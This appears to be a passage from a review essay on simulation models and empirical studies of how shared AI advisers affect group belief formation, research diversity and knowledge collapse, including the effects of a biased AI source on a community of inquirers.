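The result depends heavily on the global AI using a single set of weights for every topic. If it could give doctors more weight on medicine and farmers more weight on crops, it could copy the local AIs exactly and the disadvantage would disappear. Large language models may well do some of this, since a question about heart disease presumably draws more on medical text than on farming forums. This theoretical model is better read as a warning against treating everyone as equally informed about everything than as an argument against large AI systems.

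### When people ignore distant opinions

*Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) adds an "oracle" to the bounded-confidence model, where inquirers ignore opinions too far from their own. The oracle reported the plain average of everyone's opinions, and those who consulted it gave it a weight of between 1% and 32%. The simulations had 500 inquirers with starting opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the truth was 0.8.

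When nobody had any access to the truth, an oracle that everyone consulted always united the group, even at a weight of 1%. People took the oracle's opinion into account however far it was from their own, which they did not do with human colleagues. But the group united around 0.5, the average of the starting opinions, so everyone ended up 0.3 away from the truth.

Rodrigo also tried letting people consult the oracle only when its opinion was close to their own. The group then usually stayed split into clusters, much as it did without an oracle. A single cluster occasionally formed when people tolerated fairly distant opinions and gave the oracle little weight. Rodrigo suggests that the oracle's weak influence gives clusters time to merge before their opinions move too far apart to affect each other.

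When everyone had some access to the truth, they all reached it, with or without the oracle. Rodrigo had expected the oracle to speed this up, but it often caused delay, especially when people gave it a lot of weight and gave the evidence little. They first converged on the oracle's average and then moved slowly together towards the true value of 0.8. Once everyone agrees, the oracle only repeats what they already think, and the weight they give it reduces the weight they give the evidence. If people give the evidence a weight of 1% and consult no oracle, their remaining distance from the truth shrinks by 1% per round. If they also give an oracle a weight of 32%, it shrinks by about 0.7% at best. People who consulted the oracle only when it was close to their own view avoided most of this delay.

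The oracle was most useful when only some people had access to the truth. Without it, informed people who strongly trusted their evidence moved towards 0.8 so fast that they left the others behind, and the group split. With an oracle that everyone consulted and gave enough weight, the whole group reached 0.8 even when only 5% had access to the truth. This makes sense because informed people keep moving until they reach 0.8, so the group can't settle into agreement anywhere else.

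Rodrigo then had the oracle average only the opinions of informed people, which is like training a model only on scientific papers. To Rodrigo's surprise, this made little difference to how close people's opinions came to the truth. In one illustrative run, the oracle reached 0.8 while the group stayed badly split. Only 5% of people could consult it, and they did so only when its opinion was near their own, so it did little for the people who needed it.

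This seems to conflict with the three-person example, where training weights mattered a great deal, but the two models differ in when evidence arrives. In the aggregator model, all the evidence comes at the start, so any distortion in how the group weights it is permanent. Rodrigo's informed inquirers receive evidence in every round, which gradually corrects the distortion. A community that keeps investigating can therefore tolerate a poorly weighted aggregator much better than one that only discusses old information.

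### An AI with evidence of its own

In both models, the AI gets all its information from people. This simplification is reasonable for a chatbot that summarises opinion, but not for an AI that runs experiments or tests its own code.

Suppose the AI in the three-person example now starts with a private signal as reliable as each person's. Ideally it would have a quarter of the influence on the final belief. Instead it has 18% with fast updating and 67% with slow updating, because w is the weight of the AI's first output, whatever that output is based on. Slow updating is then a serious drawback, even though the AI's evidence is sound.

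If the AI also gives its own finding some fixed weight in every round, the group always ends up at that finding, however small the weight. In the long run, neither the people's own signals nor the training weights affect what the group believes. This would be excellent if the AI had found the truth, but disastrous if it had made a mistake.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates a population of 1,000 in which the best behaviour occasionally changes. People can either investigate for themselves, which takes effort and may fail, or copy others without effort. Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that effortless copying brings such a population no long-run benefit. Copying spreads as long as it leaves people better off than investigating, but the more people copy, the fewer notice when the best behaviour changes. In the simulations,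 about 58% of the population had the right behaviour in the long run. Adding an AI that copied the population's average, and that people could learn from without effort, left that figure unchanged.

The result changed when the AI could investigate the world itself. The population did substantially better if the AI could investigate easily and was usually right, but worse if it was often wrong and investigated often because doing so was easy. People could largely protect themselves by checking the AI's answer and investigating on their own when the answer failed the check. Assuming that an AI has no evidence of its own therefore leaves out the largest possible benefits and some of the largest risks.

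### Slow updating in a changing world

The case for slow updating also depends on the facts staying the same. Collins and colleagues varied how often their AI updated and found that beyond some point more frequent updates brought little benefit, while very rare updates left the population worse off, especially when the world changed faster. Developers may therefore face a tradeoff, because an AI that updates slowly is less exposed to its own influence but more likely to pass on outdated information.

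Experiments with real language models show the same trade-off. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained successive generations of a small model on statements about where 2,000 fictional people lived. In one set of runs, 30% of each generation's training text was fresh and the previous model had written the rest. Some models continued from the previous generation's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, while others restarted from the original weights. When nobody moved, the continued models gave the right city for 65% of people, compared with 19% for the restarted models. When 40% of people moved between generations, the continued models were still more accurate, but they named an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the restarted models.

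Le also ran experiments on model collapse, the loss of quality when models train on the output of earlier models. A very simple word-prediction model that trained only on its own output for twelve generations lost about four fifths of the rare words in its training text. It kept about three quarters of them when each generation included 30% fresh human text, and lost none when the training text included all the earlier text. So models that learn from their own output don't inevitably deteriorate if original human text stays in the mix. These models were all tiny by current standards, and the experiments don't establish how fast a large commercial system would lose rare knowledge.

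### When people stop finding things out

In the aggregator model, the AI redistributes influence, but everyone's original evidence still exists. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a deeper problem, in which a good AI leads people to stop gathering evidence at all.

In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people work to understand their own case, they also produce a little general knowledge that everyone can use, but they don't take this benefit to others into account. The AI gives advice only about the particular case. The better its advice, the less effort people make, and the less they add to general knowledge. Existing general knowledge also becomes outdated. As general knowledge shrinks, effort brings even less benefit,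 so people reduce it further.

Whether this spiral eliminates all general knowledge depends on how strongly people reduce their effort. Suppose the burden of effort grows as effort to the power k. When the stock of general knowledge X is very small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X^(1/(2(k−1))). If k is below 1.25, that exponent is greater than 2, so as X shrinks, people's effort falls faster than the effort needed and the remaining knowledge disappears, an end state called "knowledge collapse". A community that starts with plenty of knowledge can avoid collapse if the AI is only moderately accurate, but above a certain accuracy it happens from every starting point.

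This conclusion rests on strong assumptions: that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge and, in the basic model, that the AI contributes no general knowledge. When Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar let AI generate some general knowledge without human effort, the collapsed state retains some of it. An AI that makes its own discoveries could keep that amount high. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts with no overlapping generations, and argues that a more realistic population would change its results on stability.

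Some evidence supports the first step of the spiral. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for help. Another study found a similar pattern for Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT can replace. But fewer public answers don't necessarily mean programmers know less, and neither finding shows general knowledge collapsing.

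Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, also find that using AI can make sense for each individual and still leave society worse off, as models retrain on a growing share of AI output. Le works out where such a process would stop. Suppose that everyone can either ask the AI for free or find out for themselves at a cost c, expressed as a share of what a right answer is worth, and that the next model trains on what they write. If the AI's accuracy is above 1 − c, more people ask it, fewer supply fresh facts, and its accuracy falls. If its accuracy is below 1 − c, the reverse happens. The AI therefore settles at an accuracy of 1 − c, or 70% when finding out costs 30% of the value of a right answer, and people do no better on average than they did without it.

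People do benefit from the AI on average if their costs of investigating differ. In Le's model, when costs range evenly from 0 to 60%, with the same average of 30%, the average payoff is 0.84 with the AI and 0.70 without it. The gains go to those who find it hardest to investigate.

One proposed remedy is to make the AI's personal advice deliberately less precise. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show that this can preserve the incentive to learn, but it also withholds help that would benefit people today. In their model, better ways of pooling what people discover always raise welfare and make collapse less likely. Le considers people who check the AI's answer and work out the answer themselves when it is wrong. If checking reduces the payoff by 5% of a right answer's value and working it out reduces it by 30%, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. In both Le's model and that of Collins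 and colleagues, checking works because it brings in new information about the world, which asking a second AI trained on the same text would not do. Neither study tested this with real users.

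## Does a shared AI adviser narrow the search for better answers?

In the models so far, inquirers compare two options or estimate a number. Much research is instead a search among combinations of choices. A team developing a drug has to choose how to screen molecules, which animal to test them on and how to recruit patients, among other things, and a choice that works well in one combination may fail in another. If many teams ask the same AI for advice, they might all find a good combination sooner, or all stop at the same mediocre one.

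### Searching a landscape

The usual model of such a search is the NK landscape, which comes from theoretical biology. A strategy consists of N yes-or-no decisions. Each decision makes a contribution φ between 0 and 1, which depends on the decision itself and on K others. The strategy's score is the average contribution:

score = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ)/N

The modeller draws the contributions at random. If K is 0, the decisions don't interact, and anyone who improves them one at a time will reach the best strategy. With interactions, that method can fail even when there are only two decisions, as in this example with N = 2 and K = 1:

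| | Old data collection | New data collection |
|---|---|---|
| Old statistical method | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| New statistical method | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A team that does both things the old way scores 0.6. Changing both would raise its score to 1.0, but changing only one would lower it. The old combination is therefore a local optimum, and a team that tries one change at a time stays there.

Twenty decisions allow about a million combinations. If each decision depends on all the others, the scores are independent random numbers, and a combination is a local optimum if it scores higher than the 20 combinations that differ from it by one decision. The chance of that is 1 in 21, so such a landscape has about 50,000 local optima on average.

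David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied groups searching these landscapes in 2007 and concluded, as *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) recounts, that networks which spread solutions efficiently reduce diversity and so harm the group's performance. This resembles the Zollman effect, but bad luck plays no part because everyone sees exact scores. The group copies a good solution before anyone finds a better one. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, sparse networks do best on complex problems and dense ones on simple problems. There is some evidence from people too. In a data science competition that *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes, groups with inefficient communication networks beat those with efficient ones in every trial.

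### The same best practice for everyone

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin add an AI adviser to this kind of search. Their community has 100 inquirers on a random network, each starting with a random strategy of 20 decisions. The AI can advise on only the ten "computational" decisions, such as how to analyse data. The other ten might include how to work with patients. In the main runs, K is 9 and each inquirer has the expertise to change only ten of the 20 decisions without help.

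In each round, an inquirer does one of three things: copy the whole strategy of its best-scoring neighbour, change one decision within its expertise, or ask the AI. It keeps the new strategy only if the score improves, and the round ends either way. In the main runs, inquirers consider copying a neighbour in 10% of rounds. At a "use rate" of 0.25, they ask the AI in a quarter of the remaining rounds and explore on their own in 67.5% of all rounds.

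The first AI that Fazelpour and colleagues tested finds the highest-scoring inquirer in the community and recommends that inquirer's ten computational decisions to everyone. Like the global aggregator, it gets all its information from the group, but it passes on one member's practice rather than an average.

How well this works depends mainly on how separate the two halves of the problem are. With K = 9, each decision's contribution depends on ten decisions, including itself. Modularity is the share of those ten that are in the same half as the decision. At a modularity of 1, the two halves are independent, while at 0.6, an average of four of the ten are in the other half.

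Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities without AI. The uniform adviser reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average. They measured diversity as the number of decisions on which two inquirers differ, averaged over all pairs and summed over rounds. When modularity was 0.8 or more, low to moderate use of the AI reliably raised the community's final average score. At 0.7 or less, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use lowered the score.

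Losing diversity was not always bad. On the modular problems, diversity fell more and scores improved, because inquirers converged on decisions that suited them all.

The AI also helped more early on than later. It raised scores substantially in the first tenth of the rounds, regardless of the inquirers' expertise. A small gain lasted to the end when each inquirer could change only five decisions on their own, but the early gain often turned into a loss when each could change 15. A capable community has more to lose because its members would have searched widely without help. A short trial of such a tool could show a benefit and miss the later loss.

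### Premature convergence and wasted rounds

Fazelpour and colleagues identify two mechanisms behind the losses, one of which is premature convergence. When inquirers keep adopting the current leader's computational decisions, they stop searching other parts of the landscape, and the whole community can end up on the leader's local optimum. The benefits therefore shrink as use rises, even on highly modular problems.

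The other mechanism is that teams waste rounds on advice they reject. Suppose that in the two-decision example the AI can advise on the statistical method but not on data collection. The best team does both things the new way, so the AI recommends the new statistical method to everyone. A team that does both the old way would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 if it followed this advice, so it rejects the advice and loses a round. Copying the best team's whole strategy would have brought it to 1.0, but only the best team's neighbours can do that.

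At the highest use rate in the simulations, 0.875, inquirers explore on their own in about 11% of rounds, compared with 90% without AI. They discover less, so their neighbours have fewer good strategies to copy.

### Randomised and personalised advice

One possible remedy is for the AI to pick someone at random from the top tenth of the community and recommend their decisions, instead of always recommending the leader's. This helped when the two halves of the problem were fully separate, and it preserved the AI's benefits even under heavy use. It didn't help when the halves were closely linked, because it only changed which unsuitable recommendation each inquirer received.

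Jingyi Wu's *Better than Best* (2023) gives a reason randomising can work. In Wu's simulations, groups whose members copied a solution better than their own outperformed groups whose members always copied the best one, as long as they didn't copy too often. Copying less selectively preserved transient diversity.

The other remedy is personalised advice, in which the AI tells each inquirer who asks which single change among the ten computational decisions would most improve their own strategy. This advice produced substantial gains on the closely linked problems where uniform advice had failed. At low rates of use, it also preserved or slightly increased diversity, because inquirers with different strategies received different advice.

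Personalised advice is tailored to the asker, but it also changes one decision at a time, while uniform advice changes ten. To separate these effects, Fazelpour and colleagues tested an AI that, like the uniform adviser, recommends some member's full set of ten computational decisions, but chooses the set that would score best alongside the asker's other ten decisions. It substantially outperformed the uniform adviser, so the tailoring seems to be what matters.

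On fully separate problems, however, randomised advice was slightly better than personalised advice at every use rate. Any good set of computational decisions suits everyone on these problems, so tailoring adds little. Personalised advice also leads each inquirer up the nearest peak, which may be a low one. And it uses up rounds that could have gone into exploring the other half of the problem, where the advice doesn't help.

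Further runs supported both explanations. An AI that could recommend two changes at once did better than one limited to a single change. Gains also rose when about three quarters of each inquirer's expertise lay in the half that the AI could not advise on, especially when the halves were fully separate. If this carries over to real research, a laboratory that adopts a good AI for data analysis should probably shift some staff effort to work the AI can't do.

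### What the simulation takes for granted

The uniform adviser always has correct information about who currently has the best strategy. The personalised one has more information, including every detail of how an inquirer works, and can predict exactly what an untried change would do. Fazelpour and colleagues found that a version that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse. Even so, real teams rarely write down everything they do, and much of what makes a method work in one laboratory is tacit. So the results for personalised advice are best read as an estimate of what it could achieve under very good conditions.

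In the model, inquirers also know their own scores exactly and adopt only real improvements, so bad advice wastes at most one round. In real science, a flawed method can look like an improvement for years, so Fazelpour and colleagues expect unsuitable advice to do much more harm there.

Other assumptions probably make the uniform adviser look worse than it would be. The use rate is fixed, so inquirers keep asking even after a long run of useless answers, whereas real researchers would presumably ask less. This AI also can't find a combination that nobody is using yet, but a system that ran its own search could add new strategies to the pool.

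Real scientists, too, consider more than how well an idea scores. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own recent papers. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, which they considered less novel but more likely to be true. This preference could protect diversity by keeping people near their different starting points, but it could also make it harder for an adviser to move anyone off a local optimum.

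*Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity* (2025) raises the more basic objection that landscape models assume scientists with the same evidence agree on how good each approach is. When scientists disagree, a shared AI might spread one standard of quality along with its advice, and a model that gives each approach a single score can't represent this.

### Monocultures of knowing

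Fazelpour and colleagues built their model to examine a worry that Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett set out in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). Growing a single crop is efficient, but one pest can ruin the whole harvest. Messeri and Crockett fear a similar "monoculture of knowing", in which the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the rest. They give an earlier example from social science, where questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour as online studies became popular, because questionnaires are easier to run online.

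Scientists might not notice that their search has narrowed. Messeri and Crockett describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are exploring all testable hypotheses when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. A large number of new results would strengthen the illusion.

The simulation covers only part of this worry. Its inquirers can settle on one approach too early, but they can't neglect a question, because they all work on the same problem.

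Experiments on AI-generated ideas give some support to the worry that a shared AI adviser narrows the search. Bao and colleagues asked 26 models for hypotheses about the same scientific puzzles. Models without a reasoning step produced very similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. Every model was less likely than human scientists to propose that an effect does not exist. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that AI ideas covered a much narrower range of types than human ideas that started from the same literature. The AI ideas were mostly of types that combine existing work, and these patterns held across model families.

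*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports a pilot study that is closer to the case of a shared adviser. One small model, Claude Haiku, suggested a research direction to each of 24 researchers in three AI-related areas. In two cases, a pair of researchers received essentially the same idea, both times about measuring uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images. The paper connects such overlap with coarse descriptions of the researchers, which fits the simulation's finding that advice has to take account of context. With 24 people and one suggestion each, the pilot is too small to show how common such overlap is.

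### Has AI narrowed published research?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. The distance from the centre of a sample of papers to its furthest paper was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper.

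AI use was correlated with the availability of data, but hardly at all with a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. Questions with little data would therefore be neglected, which is roughly what Messeri and Crockett feared. Individual scientists also have a strong incentive to use AI, because those who did received 4.84 times more citations.

The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a measured decline in the range of science. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow set of papers to a broad literature doesn't narrow it unless AI also draws researchers away from more varied work. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data was conventional machine learning, such as image classifiers, which is quite different from a chatbot that advises everyone.

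Research can be narrower as a whole even when individual papers are more original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways and to introduce new objects of study. Both could be true if many researchers each combined ideas in unusual ways but all worked in the same few data-rich areas.

The evidence on methods is thinner. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) examined 227 million works across 46 fields. Works that used AI to collect or analyse data were concentrated on fewer topics and relied more on conventional statistical models than those using other methods. This suggests that AI has not yet brought many new ways of analysing data, though it doesn't show that older methods are disappearing.

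Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for narrowing in the literature as a whole by measuring how much vocabulary differed between pairs of papers, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Vocabulary diversity was flat in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but the fall began long before chatbots and may have slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences it appeared to drop sharply after 2022, but most of that drop came from standard passages on topics such as licensing and authors' roles. Removing 105 boilerplate terms brought the trend much closer to flat.

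This is the best evidence against a large, general narrowing so far. It is less informative about small changes, because two randomly chosen papers share so little vocabulary that a specialty could narrow considerably without changing the average much.

Bao and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion about medicine. In 38.9 million papers on medicine and social science, they found that the range of medical topics widened after ChatGPT's release and then shrank. They used titles and abstracts rather than full texts, which may partly explain the disagreement. They also found that the share of abstracts reporting a null result, meaning a finding that an effect or difference was absent, had been rising before ChatGPT and then fell in both fields. A comparison of before and after can't prove that AI was the cause, and researchers may just be leaving null results out of abstracts that AI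 helps them write. Even that would harm the search, because others would be more likely to spend time on ideas already tested without success.

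## What does a biased AI do to the group's beliefs?

An AI can slant a group's beliefs without anyone intending it to. A model that learned about a drug mostly from the manufacturer's publicity may overstate the benefits whenever someone asks. Correcting it in one conversation rarely changes what it tells the next person. Until the developer changes it, the model resembles the agents described in *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015), whose reports lean one way and who never revise their views.

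### A source that never gives up

Holman and Bruner were writing about drug companies, not AI. Their main example is DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and the largest found that it increased miscarriages. Yet a free reference book, in which manufacturers supplied the entries, listed DES for this use until 1969. Doctors wrote about 100,000 DES prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s.

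In the model, doctors choose between two drugs and are unsure about both. For each drug, a doctor keeps two numbers, α and β, which work like running counts of successes and failures, and expects a success rate of α/(α + β). Every round, the doctor gives N patients whichever drug has the higher expected rate, then updates the counts with the results and those of network neighbours. The company tests only its own drug. If that drug succeeds with probability p, the company's results come from a distribution with success rate p + b, where b is the bias. The doctors give these results the same weight as anyone else's.

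Suppose the company's drug succeeds 50% of the time, the better drug succeeds 51% of the time, and b is 0.03. Even if every doctor starts with correct beliefs and prescribes the better drug, one will eventually switch, because only the company is then testing its drug, and its reported success rate of about 53% slowly raises the doctors' estimates. The doctor who switches reports honest results, which help to correct the estimates. Once enough colleagues have switched too, they discover that the drug is worse and go back to the better one. The company is then again the only source of new results about its drug.

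Holman and Bruner conclude that the community never converges to the truth, meaning that it can't stay there. The doctors may all prescribe the better drug for a while, but in this example they don't settle permanently on either drug. Over the last 1,000 rounds of a 2,000-round simulation, six doctors in a wheel network prescribed the better drug 42% of the time, compared with 63% in a complete network.

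A rough calculation explains these figures. If a doctor sees k honest studies of the company's drug for each company study, the average reported success rate is p + b/(1 + k). This matches the better drug's rate when

k = b/Δ − 1

where Δ is the better drug's real advantage. Here k is 2. In the complete network everyone sees every result, so two doctors out of six can supply the honest studies for the whole group, which leaves about 67% on the better drug. On the wheel, most doctors see results from only four doctors, including themselves, so about half of them need to be testing the company's drug at any time.

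Holman and Bruner therefore propose denser links among honest inquirers as one of their two remedies, the opposite of what the Zollman effect would suggest. But more links aren't enough when the bias b is 0.08, because k is then 7 and six doctors can't supply that many honest studies. In the simulations with that bias and a fixed network, the doctors almost never came to prescribe the better drug.

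### A group with only two hypotheses

The basic bandit model, in which B's success rate is either 0.55 or 0.45, gives a different result. Suppose B is really better and a biased AI reports ten trials of B each round, drawn at a success rate of 0.4. An honest study of ten trials adds 0.2 on average to the log-odds that B is better. The AI's report averages two more failures than successes, which subtracts 0.4 and so cancels two honest studies.

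Ten honest inquirers who all test B and share everything still gain 1.6 per round on average, and can converge permanently on the truth. Using the better option protects them because it also produces evidence about the option the AI disparages. Holman and Bruner's doctors lack this protection because prescribing the better drug gives them no new evidence about the company's drug.

The two-hypothesis group is in danger if too many of its members stop testing. If only two still test, their honest evidence just offsets the AI's, and if only one does, credences fall on average. When starting credences are random, about 5% of groups of ten start with two or fewer testers. Without the AI, only the 0.1% of groups with no testers would start at such a disadvantage.

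The biased AI also keeps reporting after everyone else has stopped, so credences keep falling instead of staying constant. Ten more rounds of its reports would lower a credence of 0.4 to about 0.01. Even if the AI then stopped reporting, an honest tester running ten trials a round would need about 22 rounds on average to raise that credence to 0.5. The honest AI that keeps testing an unpopular option could prevent this fall, but it would have to run more than 20 trials a round to outweigh the biased one.

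If B is worse and the AI promotes it, the group behaves more like Holman and Bruner's doctors. The members reject B, the AI's reports slowly revive their interest, and they test and reject it again. In this model, a biased AI can make the group permanently reject a good new idea, but the group has to keep debunking a bad idea that the AI promotes.

### Stubborn members in averaging models

In averaging models, this kind of participant is called a stubborn agent, meaning one that gives weight only to its own opinion. If there is only one stubborn agent and everyone hears from it, directly or through others, the whole group ends up with its opinion, as happened with the AI that always gave some weight to its own finding. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove that this still happens when people see only one another's yes-or-no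 actions, which reflect their opinions with some randomness.

If everyone gives an AI a weight of 5% and divides the rest among themselves, the group's distance from the AI's opinion shrinks by 5% each round. It halves in about 14 rounds and falls to a tenth of its starting value in about 45. Adding more people doesn't change this, because they bring no new evidence.

Consensus usually becomes impossible when several stubborn agents disagree. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives an example in which one persuadable person listens equally to two stubborn ones and ends up halfway between them. The persuadable person's starting opinion doesn't affect the outcome. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) show in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* that opinions can keep fluctuating indefinitely when people meet in random pairs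 instead.

Fresh evidence limits a stubborn AI's influence without eliminating it. If people give a weight of g to evidence that points to the truth and w to the AI, they settle at

(g × truth + w × AI's opinion)/(g + w)

With equal weights, the group's beliefs stop halfway. They may also fail to settle. *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies* (Horstman, Melatos and Farokhi, 2025) studies people who watch tosses of a biased coin, update by Bayes' rule, and then move towards the average belief of their allies. When some allies are partisans who never change their beliefs, some of the other people learn a false value for the coin's bias, and some switch back and forth between the false value and the true one.

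A stubborn minority may have less sway over a group of language models than simple averaging predicts. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models respond to a peer's stated credence and used the results to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. When 10% of the agents held a fixed credence of 0.95, the average credence moved by at most 0.15, whereas simple averaging from a starting point of 0.5 would have moved it by about 0.35. The stubborn agents' main effect was to prevent consensus, which for one model fell from 91% of runs to 17%. These agents always argued for the true side, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a stubborn agent with a false belief.

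The result also depends on how the agents work. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), each agent had an adjustable level of stubbornness. As the committed minority grew from 5% to 40%, the majority's average opinion moved steadily towards the minority's, with no tipping point.

### One bias with many voices

Many people may consult the same model, and many programs may run copies of it. If each copy reports its own ten trials of B at a success rate of 0.4, five copies are enough to cancel out the evidence from ten honest inquirers. Extra copies also make the error more consistent. One biased report of ten trials has about a 17% chance of favouring B by luck, but the chance falls to about 6% when five reports are pooled.

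For a numerical estimate, the average squared error of N copies is

bias² + variance/N

so more copies remove the random part and leave the bias untouched. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* measured this directly by putting copies of one model into teams. On any given question, the copies' random errors were uncorrelated, as averaging requires, but every copy shared the model's typical error on that question. Thirty copies were worth about 1.1 independent estimates. Teams of thirty reduced a single copy's error by a median of 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the estimates had also been unbiased on each question. Three rounds of debate made the copies agree much more closely and left the shared error in place.

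Voting among copies of a model can be less accurate than asking a single copy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among many copies is almost always wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found that models often concentrate on one wrong answer in this way.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation within companies as between them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation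 is unavoidable, since two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have identical errors. The shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of a common bias.

Spiro found no clear sign that this bias had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The test compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, only about two months after ChatGPT's launch. It also had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence of what happens once people use AI routinely.

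### Can the others learn to discount it?

Holman and Bruner's other remedy lets doctors choose whom to trust. Each doctor has a bin of balls for every source, and a source's share of all the balls determines how much weight its results get. When new results arrive, the doctor calculates t, which measures how far they are from what the doctor expected, in units of the variation due to chance. The number of balls in that source's bin then changes by

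Λ × (1.96 − |t|)

where Λ sets the speed of learning. Results close to the doctor's expectations earn trust, and very surprising ones lose it.

Letting doctors adjust their trust helped a great deal. With a bias of 0.08, they prescribed the better drug 80% of the time. Often they all ended up ignoring the company. In other runs, a few kept listening because the company had already shaped their beliefs, so its results no longer surprised them.

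Larger studies make bias easier to detect because chance explains less of the difference between their results and what a doctor expects. If a doctor correctly expects a success rate of 50%, a study of 50 patients typically loses trust only if its bias is above about 14 percentage points. With 500 patients, the limit is about 4.4 points. A source below the limit still loses some relative influence because it gains trust more slowly than an honest one. Bias does the most damage when it is large enough to change people's choices but small enough to be mistaken for chance, which is why Holman and Bruner found that a very large bias could do less harm than a moderate one.

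The rule does not account for copies. Two sources that keep providing the same evidence eventually get equal weight, so ten copies of one AI would get ten shares of trust.

Trust can also come from a record of right answers. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, built a simulation from the judgements of 376 people on 1,200 general knowledge claims, half of them true. Each simulated person started with an urn holding one ball for every member of the group. In each round they picked a random claim, drew a ball to choose an informant, and learned the right answer. If the informant's probability for the claim was closer to the truth than their own, they added another ball for the informant, and otherwise they added one for themselves. After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the correlation between a person's accuracy and how often others consulted them was about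 0.81. Pooling everyone's urns let the group identify its best members faster.

This is encouraging for questions whose answers are soon known, such as weather forecasts or general knowledge. It is less helpful for open scientific questions, where nobody reveals the right answer at the end of the round.

When people can't check a source's reports against outcomes, they have to judge the source partly by what they already believe. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) examines a Bayesian model of this. In the model, someone who is 90% confident in a claim and initially expects a source to be right two thirds of the time will lower that expectation to 55% after one report against the claim, or raise it to 74% after one report in favor. These changes are the same whether the claim is true or false, so a person whom a biased AI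 has convinced of a false claim will lose trust in honest sources that contradict it. In simulated networks with moderately reliable evidence, people who updated their trust this way learned faster at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them.

### The cost of trusting everyone less

A community that can't identify the biased source might become more sceptical of everyone. Suppose ten inquirers are all testing B, and they halve the weight of every report except their own. Their average gain in log-odds falls from 1.6 to 0.9 per round. If they ignored only the biased AI, it would rise to 2.0. General scepticism weakens both the AI's reports and most of the honest evidence that outweighs them.

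In *Ignorance in Social Networks*, Ball, Koliousis and colleagues simulated how much distrust slows a group down when everyone is honest. Their inquirers gave less weight to results from people whose credences were further from their own, but always enough to prevent a permanent split. In one setting with 16 inquirers, groups that reached the truth took an average of 1,287 rounds with full trust, 1,955 with a mild discount, 3,233 with a moderate one and 7,499 with a strong one. None of these groups contained a biased source, so the figures don't measure any benefit distrust might bring.

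### An AI that is right about everything else

The hardest case for these remedies is an AI that deserves its good reputation on most questions but is biased on one. Suppose doctors apply Holman and Bruner's trust rule to an AI that reports studies of 500 patients on 20 questions. It is honest on 19 and has a bias of 0.08 on the other. Even if the doctors already know the right answers, the AI gains about 1.16Λ of trust for each honest report and loses about 1.6Λ for the biased one. Overall, it gains about 88% as much trust as a completely honest source would, so doctors keep giving its biased reports nearly full weight.

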